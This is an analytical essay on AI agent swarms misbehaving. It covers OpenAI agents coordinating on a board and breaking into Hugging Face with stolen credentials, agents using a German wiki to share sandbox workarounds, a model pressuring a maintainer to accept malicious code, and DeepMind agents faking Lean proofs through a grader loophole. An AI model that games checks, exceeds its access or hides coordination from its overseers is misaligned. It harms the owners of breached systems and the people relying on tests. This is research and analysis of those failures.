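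By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up two new boards, about five hours apart. The second became the main board, and the agent that started it didn't know about the first.

The old messages were gone, so the new agents can't have learnt the habit from them. They may have learnt it in training. OpenAI says that the research agents that created the new board had trained while an earlier board existed. Agents may also have reached the same idea independently because they were copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks with access to the same store. Both explanations could be true, and either would predict two separate inventions within five hours.

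Either way, wiping the store couldn't remove a tendency that came from the model's weights. As long as messages survive, though, they can pass habits on. METR mentions a later group of agents that rediscovered the July board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

### Few refusals, and a biased sample

METR found one agent that decided the attack was malicious and refused to join. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the agent that had asked obeyed. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

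No agent told a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that had considered it. Some decided it wasn't their task, others saw no way to do it, and some raised the problem on the board instead. By contrast, 24 per cent of the agents in a Google DeepMind experiment protested against cheating, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*.

The lack of protest may be weak evidence about agents in general. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. An agent that would have objected therefore probably never saw it. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 20,000, only 6 per cent used the board. Over 90 per cent of those users joined the attack, but we can't infer from this what the other agents would have done there.

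OpenAI's report also gives an explanation of the escalation that doesn't involve peers. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), it says that agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some took bigger risks as their reasoning effort increased. An incident from May supports this explanation: an agent searching for a missing file used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credentials, apparently without encouragement from other agents.

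Still, an agent willing to cheat on a test may not be willing to break into another company's systems, and most of these agents didn't start by doing so. There is strong evidence that the board made agents more capable. METR judges that they reached goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The board probably also made them more willing, but this is unproven. Proving it would require comparing them with similar agents that were stuck on the same tasks and had no board to find.

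### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been communicating on the public internet, through DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, published by ICT Business, reports that the site had received only about 20 edits over the previous decade. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents. They wrote their report with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026).

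The agents were given a test in which they looked up information on the web. They were supposed only to read pages, but they found a way to use their reading access to write on them. Their first successful edit was on 24 May, according to tbreak. In June, activity rose sharply as agents began to address each other, pool their answers and share ways around their restrictions.

The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, while Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts came from agents using 3,700 names over six weeks. That is about five posts per name, compared with almost 60 messages and files per agent on the Hugging Face board. The comparison is rough because an agent may have used several names, but it suggests many short exchanges rather than the long collaborations METR described.

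In some posts, agents went beyond sharing answers and discussed how they might attack the wiki itself or pose as its moderators. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* adds that they left backup pages, named so that they would survive if someone deleted pages in alphabetical order. An agent that makes such a page helps others it may never meet, much as the agents in July did when they handed over their notes.

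The agents were almost certainly OpenAI's. They described themselves that way, about 98.5 per cent of their edits came from Microsoft computers of a kind that OpenAI often uses, and OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". Ars Technica thought the agents were probably being tested on hacking ability, but the researchers, whom Clark quotes, describe a web-retrieval task, as does Willison.

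The more serious dispute is about disclosure. According to the researchers, OpenAI found out about the wiki while the agents were still using it, and activity fell sharply a day later. The public learnt of it only in September. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that attack. The full extent of the activity is also unknown. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites agents had used, and Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional sites.

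The wiki is weaker evidence of influence between agents than its size suggests. The agents gave each other information they all wanted, and the published accounts don't show any agent changing another's goals or talking it out of an objection. An agent that read about a way around its restrictions and then used it did learn misconduct from a peer, but it had probably already broken the rules on its own, or at least gone looking for help.

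### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5, like OpenAI's agents, had attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test. According to Anderson, the model pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

The institute also found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs of the test. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. These accounts are somewhat like the notes that agents leave for their successors, but they give the next agent a means of acting rather than a reason to act.

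Anderson's account doesn't make clear whether the agents that coordinated were the ones that pressured the maintainer, or whether any agent persuaded another to take part. He considers this case less egregious than the attack on Hugging Face. He again cautions about selection, since agents that found each other this way may already have been looking for a way around the rules.

Because a different company trained these agents, the case still makes it less likely that unauthorised cooperation comes from a peculiarity of OpenAI's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is a guess. Confirming it would help show whether such training causes the cooperation.

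### Which of the cases show radicalisation?

| Case | Spontaneous or prompted | Persuasion or information-sharing | Harm | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Largely prompted: people set up the agents and instructed the most prolific manipulators | Attempts at manipulation, much promotion of cryptocurrency | Risk of fraud and leaked data; Simula gives no figure for losses | No measured rate of refusal |
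| Hugging Face attack | Spontaneous: agents had a task but no instruction to communicate or attack | Mostly information-sharing, with orders and some persuasion | Agents broke into a company's systems and took private code | One clear refusal, one veto, no warning to humans |
| German wiki | Spontaneous | Almost entirely information-sharing | Thousands of unwanted edits and compromised test results | None reported among the agents |
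| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Spontaneous coordination during a test | Sharing of accounts and information; pressure on a human | Attempted attack on public software | None reported among the agents |

None of the four cases shows agents' stated views becoming more extreme. Moltbook contains plenty of extreme text, but people told agents to write some of it, and Simula's figures cover the forum as a whole rather than changes in individual agents. On the German wiki and in the UK tests, agents colluded to get around rules, which doesn't require any of them to adopt more extreme views.

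The attack on Hugging Face is the only one of these cases with signs of the other kind of radicalisation, a growing willingness to take extreme action. Agents that started out trying to pass a test ended up breaking into another company, often after noting that they had no permission. At least two came to accept the loss of their own task after other agents pressed them.

As Anderson observes, the swarm stayed focused on its cybersecurity test throughout and never moved on to anything more ambitious. The agents did become more extreme in what they would do to pass. METR's evidence on how peers contributed to this consists largely of individual transcripts. Researchers could use the same transcripts for a stronger test by comparing the riskiest step each agent considered acceptable before it found the board with the riskiest step it accepted a few hours later.

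## What human societies can and cannot tell us

Words such as radicalisation, rumour and fraud come from the study of people. Applying them to agents suggests that what we know about human groups can help to predict what agents will do. The suggestion rests on an argument from analogy:

1. A process harms human groups because those groups have certain features.
2. Populations of agents have the same features.
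3. So the process is likely to harm populations of agents too.

Whether a pattern in human societies would recur among AI agents depends on what causes it. Bank runs happen because no bank keeps enough cash to pay all its depositors at once, so anyone who expects the others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. Agents managing those accounts would have the same reason, whether or not they felt anything. Blood feuds happen because people love their relatives and resent attacks on them, so agents would need something with the same effect to have feuds of their own.

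An argument from human societies to AI agents fails if the agents lack the human feature it depends on, but something else may still lead them to cause the same harm. For example, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the evidence suggests they wanted to pass a test rather than that they were driven by hatred or humiliation.

### Radical opinions and radical acts

In *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization*, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko define political radicalisation as a change in beliefs, feelings and behaviour towards greater support for a political conflict. Their article *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008) identifies twelve ways this happens. In ten of them, people react to a perceived threat to a group they identify with.

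A later chapter, *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026), sorts the mechanisms by level. Individuals may have a personal or political grievance, slide from small illegal acts into larger ones, follow a friend or relative who is already radical, or lose their old ties and become open to new people and ideas. Like-minded groups may drift to extremes, compete with the state or with other militants, or become so isolated that members rely on each other to know what is true. Whole populations may come to support violence because of outside threats, hatred of an enemy they no longer see as human, or the example of martyrs.

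Isolation has a clear counterpart among agents. Those on the Hugging Face message board relied on each other for information about how their test worked, and their mistaken belief about it lasted for days. The slide from small acts to large ones also has a clear counterpart, since those agents began with notes about missing files and ended with a break-in. Love for a radicalised relative has no obvious counterpart. It is unclear whether grievance has one, because the overworked agents who complained about their manager may only have been continuing a familiar story. The same is true of loyalty to a group. One agent on the board wrote that it should obey the collective, but it may have learnt this in training to work under other agents.

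McCauley and Moskalenko's most useful idea for the study of agents is their separation of opinion from action. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026) places people's opinions on a scale from neutral to belief in a personal duty to commit violence, and their actions on a separate scale from inactive to committing terrorist acts. An article from START, an American terrorism research centre, quotes their reason for this: "99 percent of those with radical ideas never act", while many people join in radical action without radical ideas.

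Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory are an example of people who mostly hold radical ideas without acting on them. Millions of Americans shared its beliefs and some followers joined the Capitol riot in January 2021, but Moskalenko and McCauley (2021), in *QAnon*, judge the threat of radical action from them to be relatively small. People can also act without first holding radical ideas. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), a review, McCauley and Moskalenko note that some of the people studied by the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman developed a radical ideology only after joining a militant group through friends or family.

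The difference between holding radical ideas and acting on them matters to anyone trying to identify threats. Suppose that in a population of a million, 10,000 people have radical ideas and 1 per cent of them act, while another 100 people act without such ideas. Someone who watches everyone with radical ideas will watch 9,900 harmless people and miss half of the 200 who act.

The same warning applies to agents, since an owner who looked only for extreme opinions would have found little to worry about on the Hugging Face board. But the figure of 99 per cent probably doesn't carry over. Most people with radical ideas have strong reasons not to act on them, such as the risk of prison or death, their families, or not knowing how to build a bomb. An agent that already has the tools can act with one command and has much less to lose. Safety training may still stop it, but nobody has measured how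 often it does so for agents with extreme views.

Most studies of terrorism look only at known terrorists, and few compare them with radicals who stayed non-violent. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one such comparison, between 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda and 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. Both groups had experienced some exclusion from society and distrusted the government, but the non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, been to university and had jobs. This kind of comparison would be easier with agents, because researchers could run the same context hundreds of times and compare the copies that acted with those that only talked.

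### Do discussions push agents to extremes?

In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked people to rate their opinions, discuss them in a group until they agreed, and then rate them again. Discussion moved the groups further in the direction they already favoured. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It can leave a group united, so it differs from the kind of polarisation that splits a population into two camps.

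The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two explanations in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) for why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. Members of a group that leans one way know more arguments for that side, so discussion mostly gives each of them new reasons to lean further. People also compare themselves with others. Someone who thought of himself as a bold critic of the government may find that he is only average in the group, and become bolder to keep his self-image.

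Neither explanation fits copies of one model very well. They learnt the same arguments in training, so they have fewer new ones to offer each other, and it is unclear whether they care how they compare with each other. Polarisation should therefore be weaker among agents, and *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found none.

Each group had four agents with starting opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, an average of 1.5. After discussion, the average had moved 0.09 points towards the middle over 24 runs. The results had a standard deviation of 0.56, so the standard error is 0.56/√24, or about 0.11. These data are consistent with a small shift in either direction, but not with a shift of half a point towards the extreme.

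Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to the agents' descriptions to see whether it would produce polarisation. Agents that preferred saying what they thought over taking a middle position talked two and a half times as much, but their final positions were about the same. Agents that were easily won over by unfamiliar arguments moved 0.19 points towards the extreme, too little to rule out chance.

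Agents may have the opposite problem, agreeing too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. The puzzle shows four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. (The answer is the vowel and the odd number.)

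Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the agent groups and 96 per cent when the agents used a reasoning mode. To stop the agents from recalling the textbook answer, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Nearly all the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

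Shao also ran the original puzzle without letting the agents see one another's messages. Agreement in the ordinary mode fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it had come from discussion. In the reasoning mode it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent. Those agents had mostly reached the same answer on their own, probably because they could solve the familiar version. An observer who saw only the unanimous votes couldn't have known whether the agents had conformed or agreed independently.

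*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites several experiments in which agents interacting in networks developed echo chambers and human-like polarisation, and others in which agents converged. Both results may be right, because an agent that hears only from those who share its view is in a different position from one in a group of four.

Discussion doesn't always make people more extreme. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that deliberative polls, organised discussions among a cross-section of citizens, narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Conversations between people and language models showed no such effect. Since group discussion doesn't reliably polarise people, we can't assume from human behaviour that it will polarise AI agents.

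### One exposure or several

Comparisons with disease depend on the assumption that one contact can be enough. The sociologist Damon Centola distinguishes simple contagion, where a single exposure is enough, from complex contagion, where people need to see several others adopt something before they do. News of a job vacancy can spread by simple contagion, but people usually need more reassurance before joining a risky protest.

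The difference affects which networks help an idea spread. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola placed volunteers in online health communities and tracked who signed up for a health forum. About 54 per cent joined in clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also connected to each other, compared with about 38 per cent in random networks. Random links carry news further, but clusters let people hear about the forum from several contacts.

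Suppose that each agent hears from five others chosen at random, and that a share x of the population has adopted an idea. The chance that an agent hears from at least one adopter is

1 − (1 − x)⁵

and the chance that it hears from at least two is

1 − (1 − x)⁵ − 5x(1 − x)⁴

Suppose a person meets five randomly chosen members of a population. If 2 per cent of the population has adopted an idea, the person has a 9.6 per cent chance of meeting at least one adopter and a 0.4 per cent chance of meeting at least two. If 40 per cent has adopted it, the chances are 92 and 66 per cent. An idea that needs two exposures is therefore very hard to start, but its disadvantage relative to an idea that needs only one shrinks as it becomes common.

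Agents show both simple and complex contagion, so neither describes influence among them in general. The relay message on Microsoft's platform needed only one exposure, and in Vaid's experiments a single accepted cheat was enough to influence many agents. In De Marzo's experiments, an agent's choice depended on how many others had already chosen, as in Granovetter's threshold model. An instruction or a working method will probably spread after one exposure, while a preference may need several.

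Complex contagion, in which people adopt an idea only after several others have endorsed it, gives human groups some protection because a lone fanatic counts as only one source. This protection is much weaker among agents, because one person can run dozens of accounts, and copies of a model that have made the same mistake look like independent sources.

### What is left after a hundred retellings

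A rumour also changes as it spreads. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed each text through 100 separate chains of 100 agents on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and was told to share the important parts with the next agent.

One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 details that the researchers could track, such as names, sums, quotations and expressions of doubt. On average, about nine of them survived, and the text shrank to around 50 words. The chains were already close to nine details after 20 steps. If each retelling had lost the same share of the remaining details, about 21 would have been left at that point. Most of the loss occurred in the early retellings, and later agents passed on what remained almost intact.

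The name of the city always survived, but quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared within one to three retellings. A councilman's warning that the budget was likely to grow could therefore lose its attribution to him, the word "likely", or both.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also used ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same factual claims with different degrees of confidence. The texts' confidence initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Cautious texts became more confident and overconfident ones became less confident, until nearly all the difference between them had disappeared and the average was about 4.4.

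Strong feelings faded too. The most emotional version of a post about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of intensity. Angry and anxious posts usually still read as angry or anxious, but only 4 per cent of the posts expressing disgust still did so, and most of the remaining disgust posts came to express hope. When the last agent had to write for a human reader instead of another agent, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious dropped from 96 to 27 per cent.

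People also drop detail, doubt and sources when they retell something, so the comparison with rumours holds in that respect. But emotional content tends to spread better among people, whereas these chains made it calmer. A false rumour might therefore reach a person as a short, moderate statement with no source, which may be more dangerous than an outraged one. The study's human volunteers found the retold sweetener texts more credible and trustworthy than the originals. Readers of the retold library story answered only 42 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the original.

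The agents in these chains all used the same model and had no memory or interest in the subject. They were also told to share the important parts, which encourages summarising. Agents that can reply and add to each other's messages may behave quite differently. For example, the false accusation on Microsoft's platform grew as agents invented more evidence for it.

### Checking who is speaking

Dan Sperber and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits what they already know. If people believed everything they heard, speakers would gain so much by lying that listening would become harmful, and human communication could hardly have lasted.

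The distinction between source and content is useful because agents seem much better at judging content than sources. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of experiments with simulated societies, includes a rerun of one on fake news. Agents often wanted "independent verification" before accepting a claim. They were most sceptical of scientific falsehoods, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, which they rejected using basic geography. In nearly all of those runs, every agent disbelieved the story within five rounds.

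General knowledge doesn't help an agent check a claim about a particular situation. In the bicycle sale, an agent can't know from its training whether a rival has bid $295. It has to judge the source, often with little information. The speaker may have no history that the agent can look up, and after a few retellings the message may no longer include the claim's source.

People acquire much of their good judgement about strangers by being cheated, hearing about others who were, and remembering who did it. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory can read about many frauds, but it cannot draw on its own experience of being cheated in earlier tasks.

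### Differences that raise or lower the risk

AI agents, unlike people, can be copied and reset, which helps both defenders and attackers. An owner can delete a radicalised agent's context, which ends the problem if nothing has reached its notes or other agents. A fraudster who fails with one person has used up a chance and perhaps created a witness, but if he has access to the model an agent runs on, he can practise in private. If one message in 1,000 would fool the model, trying 3,000 different messages gives him about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, and he can then send it to every agent on that model.

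The similarity of agents mostly raises the risk, because it makes their errors coincide and can give them influence over people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents play a game in which random pairs describe things and the group gradually settles on shared expressions. A few agents helped the group agree on the people's expressions. A moderate share of agents disrupted agreement, and a large share restored it but moved the group towards the agents' own expressions. The agents started with similar expressions and changed them little, so they acted like a persistent minority although nobody had asked them to. At first people resisted partners they took for AI, but they gradually gave in.

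Easy communication speeds up both harm and correction. On the Hugging Face board, a warning could have spread as fast as the plan of attack. Anthropic points out that for agents, passing on information takes about as much effort as acting on it. People in an organisation often meet before acting because a mistake would waste weeks of work. An agent that can do the work as quickly as discuss it has less reason to ask first, so it may skip a discussion in which someone could have objected.

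Fraud is easier for agents without a lasting reputation, since they lose little when others find out. The lack of a reputation may also make radicalisation less likely, because the wish for status draws some people into violence. Sageman mentions competition for glory among the motives of Western jihadists. This difference from humans could shrink as agents keep longer memories and use platforms that record their conduct.

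The hardest difference to assess is that models learnt from human text. That text describes riots, cults, cartels and the psychology experiments designed to study them, so models may reproduce human group behaviour without its causes. Liu and colleagues found a clear example when they tested whether cooperation spreads from one individual to another. Sixteen agents played in groups of four that changed every round, and could contribute credits to a shared project. In one version, the researchers told the agents that they tended to copy the people around them.

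Contributions rose by 1.76 credits, but they were already higher in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others gave. The instruction itself had made the agents more generous. These results therefore don't show that generosity spread from one agent to another, though a researcher who looked only at the totals would have reported that it did.

An agent's imitation of people can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. An agent that writes like a cult member may have none of the commitment that makes cults dangerous, and may stop doing so when the subject changes. But an agent doesn't need a motive to imitate people. People usually have to be angry before they riot, whereas an agent might start to act like a rioter because the conversation reads like the beginning of a riot.

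### When a simulated society is evidence

*The PIMMUR Principles*, a preprint released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, sets out six conditions, abbreviated as PIMMUR, that a simulation should meet before anyone treats it as evidence about human society.

- Profile: the agents differ from one another in background, values or role.
- Interaction: they respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher has made up.
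- Memory: what happens to them carries over from one round to the next.
- Minimal control: their instructions don't ask for the behaviour under study.
- Unawareness: they can't tell which experiment they are in.
- Realism: the researcher compares the results with data on real people, not only with a mathematical model.

The review covered 576 simulations from 350 papers. About 91 per cent failed at least one condition, and only 14 simulations met all six. Six recent models identified the purpose of the experiment in 65 per cent of cases when given only the instructions. They also classified about half of the instructions as steering agents towards the result, but this figure is less reliable because their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

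Five of the experiments were then repeated under stricter conditions. In the original fake-news experiment, agents were instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

Another of the five tested the theory that people avoid being friends with two people who hate each other. Groups of three agents had to decide who was a friend and who was an enemy. When the agents received a list of everyone's relationships, 61 per cent of the groups ended up as the theory predicts, and agents often mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34 per cent. An agent with two friends who were enemies usually remarked on the problem but kept both friends.

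The abstract's claim that such effects "often vanish or reverse" is stronger than these results support. The effect shrank by less than half in both cases, and a fifth experiment, on how some members of a network come to have far more friends than others, gave much the same result as before. But the reruns show that a single sentence in the instructions can account for a large part of what looks like social behaviour.

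The principles don't apply to studies that are only about how a group of machines behaves. An experiment can therefore be poor evidence about people but good evidence about agents. Telling a model that ten others chose option A doesn't realistically simulate a human crowd, but an agent on a forum may well see a vote count in that form. A group of identical agents is also realistic as a swarm of AI agents, though not as a human community.

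A better standard for claims about agents is whether a deployed agent would encounter similar text in its work. Vaid's cheating experiments do well by this standard, since programming agents face faulty tests and see each other's code. The attempts to radicalise personas do badly, because few owners would have an agent pose as a part-time secretary and chat for 30 turns with a partner trying to make it more extreme.

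Minimal control and unawareness still matter whenever someone claims that agents developed a behaviour by themselves. The extremists placed among 104 agents were following instructions. Awareness is harder to deal with. In a pilot study, older models recognised about 51 per cent of experiments. The pilot covered only 39 papers, so the comparison with 65 per cent is rough, but the problem will probably grow as models improve. Evidence from real incidents will then become more valuable, even though researchers can't control the conditions.

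The table shows whether each comparison between agents and people holds. Where a comparison holds for only part of a process, the parts have separate rows.

| Comparison with people | Verdict | Reason | Effect of the difference on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme opinions are a poor guide to extreme action | Holds | Agents attacked Hugging Face without showing extreme political views | Little difference |
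| Few of those with radical ideas ever act | Fails as a forecast | Agents with tools can act at once and have less to lose | Probably higher |
| Grievance, love and threats to the group cause radicalisation | Mostly fails | No good evidence that agents have these motives, though they can write as if they did | Probably lower, but other causes remain |
| Isolation and small steps lead to extreme acts | Holds in part | Both appeared in the Hugging Face attack, but nobody has tested them separately | Unclear |
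| Discussion makes groups more extreme | Holds in part | Small groups of agents mostly converge; some networks polarise | Less drift to extremes, more unanimous error |
| Some things spread after one exposure | Holds | Relay messages and accepted cheats spread this way | Higher, because agents communicate faster |
| Other things need several exposures | Holds in part | Agents follow majorities, but one person can fake a majority | Higher |
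| Rumours lose their detail and sources | Holds | Quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared within a few retellings | Higher for human readers, who found some retold texts more credible |
| Rumours spread through strong emotion | Fails in the one model tested | Retelling made emotional texts calmer | Unclear |
| Listeners check claims against what they know | Holds | Agents rejected scientific falsehoods using general knowledge | Probably lower |
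| Listeners check who is speaking | Mostly fails | Agents have little experience of deceit and often no record of the speaker | Higher |

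## Whether agents can police one another

People use their own judgement to protect themselves from cheats, but they also report offenders, punish them and warn others. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which some agents tried to do the same without being told to, but failed.

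### Thirty-four fake proofs

The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures, from exercises to unsolved problems. The agents had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to tbreak, the agents had the same weights and core instructions but different mathematical personas, and the researchers presented them as peers at a scientific conference. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to get round the checks would earn no credit.

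The grader searched for four forbidden commands, confirmed that an agent had changed only the parts of the file it was allowed to edit, and ran Lean to see whether the code worked. It didn't check whether the proof established the intended statement. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent called prover-theta got stuck because the grader misread answers with nested brackets. The agent found a way round that fault, then noticed a more serious one. The list of forbidden commands left out "local notation", which lets a Lean file give a symbol a new meaning.

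With that command an agent could "prove" almost anything. A theorem of the form "if H, then G" holds automatically if the file redefines a symbol so that H becomes false, because in logic a false condition makes the whole statement true. It also holds if the redefinition makes G trivially true. The wording of the conjecture stays the same either way, so the grader accepted the file.

The agents started at 11:18 and had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. Over the next 27 minutes, agents closed the other 34 with fake proofs. The method for faking proofs spread mostly through the library. Agents that opened it to learn good technique found the fakes, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Some later shared it in private messages.

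Nine agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation, and five more did so after holding back at first. Another 24 resisted, and 62 never noticed. Nearly two in three of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating opposed it.

### Why hesitant agents gave in

Each problem closed permanently once the grader accepted a solution, which put honest agents at a disadvantage. If the cheats closed the last 34 problems at a steady pace and in random order, about 19 would be closed after 15 minutes. An agent that needed 15 minutes for a real proof would then find its problem already closed more than half the time. An agent called prover-nu tried to beat the cheats "with math alone" but gave up after they repeatedly closed problems before it could.

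Another agent saw fakes enter the library and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". This was reasonable. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often the grader catches cheats and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After it has seen k cheats succeed and none fail, its estimate of the chance that the grader will catch the next one is

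1/(k + 2)

An agent's estimate of its chance of being caught starts at one half, falls to a third after one successful cheat, and falls to about 8 per cent after ten. If cheating gains the agent g, then after k successful cheats a penalty will deter it only if it is larger than (k + 2)g. After ten successful cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 12 times the gain.

The threatened penalty was far below that. An agent without a proof already had no credit for the problem, so it lost only time if the grader rejected its fake proof.

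### What the objectors did

An agent called prover-beta lost a hard problem to another agent, looked up the winning proof in the library and saw that it was fake. It told three peers that they had been "swindled" and filed formal complaints. It wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. Another agent, prover-rho, tested the flaw on its own machine and confirmed that it worked, but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, reported the bug and left the simulation.

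Others demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the technical fixes that some agents proposed. They asked for a longer list of forbidden commands, and also for the grader to detect changes of notation and check the final theorem against the original in a separate environment. Clark notes that some of the agents that submitted such fixes had themselves cheated.

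None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to an inbox that nobody read until the run was over, and the objectors couldn't remove a fake, reopen a problem or block another agent. Prover-beta's boycott put no pressure on the cheats, who didn't need its proofs and now had one competitor fewer. The public warning may even have been risky, since prover-rho's mention of "local notation hacks" could show any agent that hadn't noticed them where to look.

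Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". It is plausible that the institutional design failed. If somebody had read the complaints and frozen submissions ten minutes after the cheating began, about 21 of the 34 problems would still have been open, assuming a steady pace. But the researchers didn't run a version in which anyone could freeze submissions, so we can't be sure that the objectors would have used that power well.

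The second half deserves more caution. The instructions forbade cheating, and the setting was a scientific conference, where the norm against faking results is strong. Prover-phi also guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". An agent that thinks examiners are watching has a good reason to object loudly. The researchers say the same split into cheats and objectors recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. But agents running on another model, or in a field with weaker norms than mathematics, might object much less.

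### Open channels or none

Paglieri and colleagues advise owners against trying to prevent all this by stopping agents from communicating. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and that owners should offer attractive channels that people can monitor. OpenAI's agents did build their own channels, on the German wiki and before the attack on Hugging Face, and hardly any of the agents in the attack objected. In DeepMind's swarm, the objectors could find the fakes only because the library was open to everyone.

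The comparison is weak. The two companies' agents differed in their models, training and tasks, any of which could explain why one group objected more. DeepMind didn't run the swarm without channels, and a lone cheat that no other agent could copy would probably have taken far longer to use up the problems. The experiment also didn't test monitoring, because nobody acted on what the agents wrote as they wrote it.

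Treating the library and the board separately would also help. The library published every accepted proof immediately, as a model for other agents to follow, while the board let agents discuss what they found. An owner could keep the board but hold back new proofs until they passed a stricter check, which would slow the spread of a cheat without stopping agents from reporting it. Running the same swarm with each channel removed in turn would show how much each contributes to cheating and to resistance.

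### Ostrom's principles

Paglieri and colleagues took their framework from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed such resources themselves for centuries, although many economists expected users to ruin any shared resource unless the state or a private owner controlled it. She identified eight principles that the successful communities tended to share.

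DeepMind's agents shared a stock of open problems and a library of proofs. Each problem one agent took left fewer for the rest. Reading a proof didn't use it up, but fake proofs could pollute the library.

| Ostrom's principle | What it would mean for agents | DeepMind's swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A register of the agents that may use the resource | 100 known agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Rewards that don't favour speed over honest work | The first accepted answer closed the problem |
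| Users help to make the rules | Agents can propose changes and vote on them | Agents could only write to an unread inbox |
| Monitoring | Agents or people inspect what others do | Any agent could read accepted proofs |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties that start small and grow with each offence | No sanctions between agents |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A procedure for challenging a proof | None |
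| Outside authorities respect users' right to organise | Owners let agents' decisions stand, within limits | Agents had no decisions to make |
| Large systems have several layers | Small groups settle minor cases and pass on serious ones | One group of 100 |

Ostrom found that a first offence usually drew only a small penalty. This spares people who made an honest mistake, and it shows everyone else that somebody is watching. In DeepMind's swarm, the system could have responded to an agent's first fake by deleting the proof and reopening the problem. After a second, it could have held the agent's submissions until someone checked them, and after a third, suspended the agent. By the formula above, catching the first few cheats matters more than threatening a large penalty later, because agents judge the risk by what has happened to others.

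Deterrence works only on an agent that has something to lose. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents in the Hugging Face swarm that set hidden tripwires to observe the program they thought would grade them, even though they understood that this could end their run. A threat would have little effect on such an agent, but taking away its access would still work, because this limits what the agent can do whether or not it cares about the penalty.

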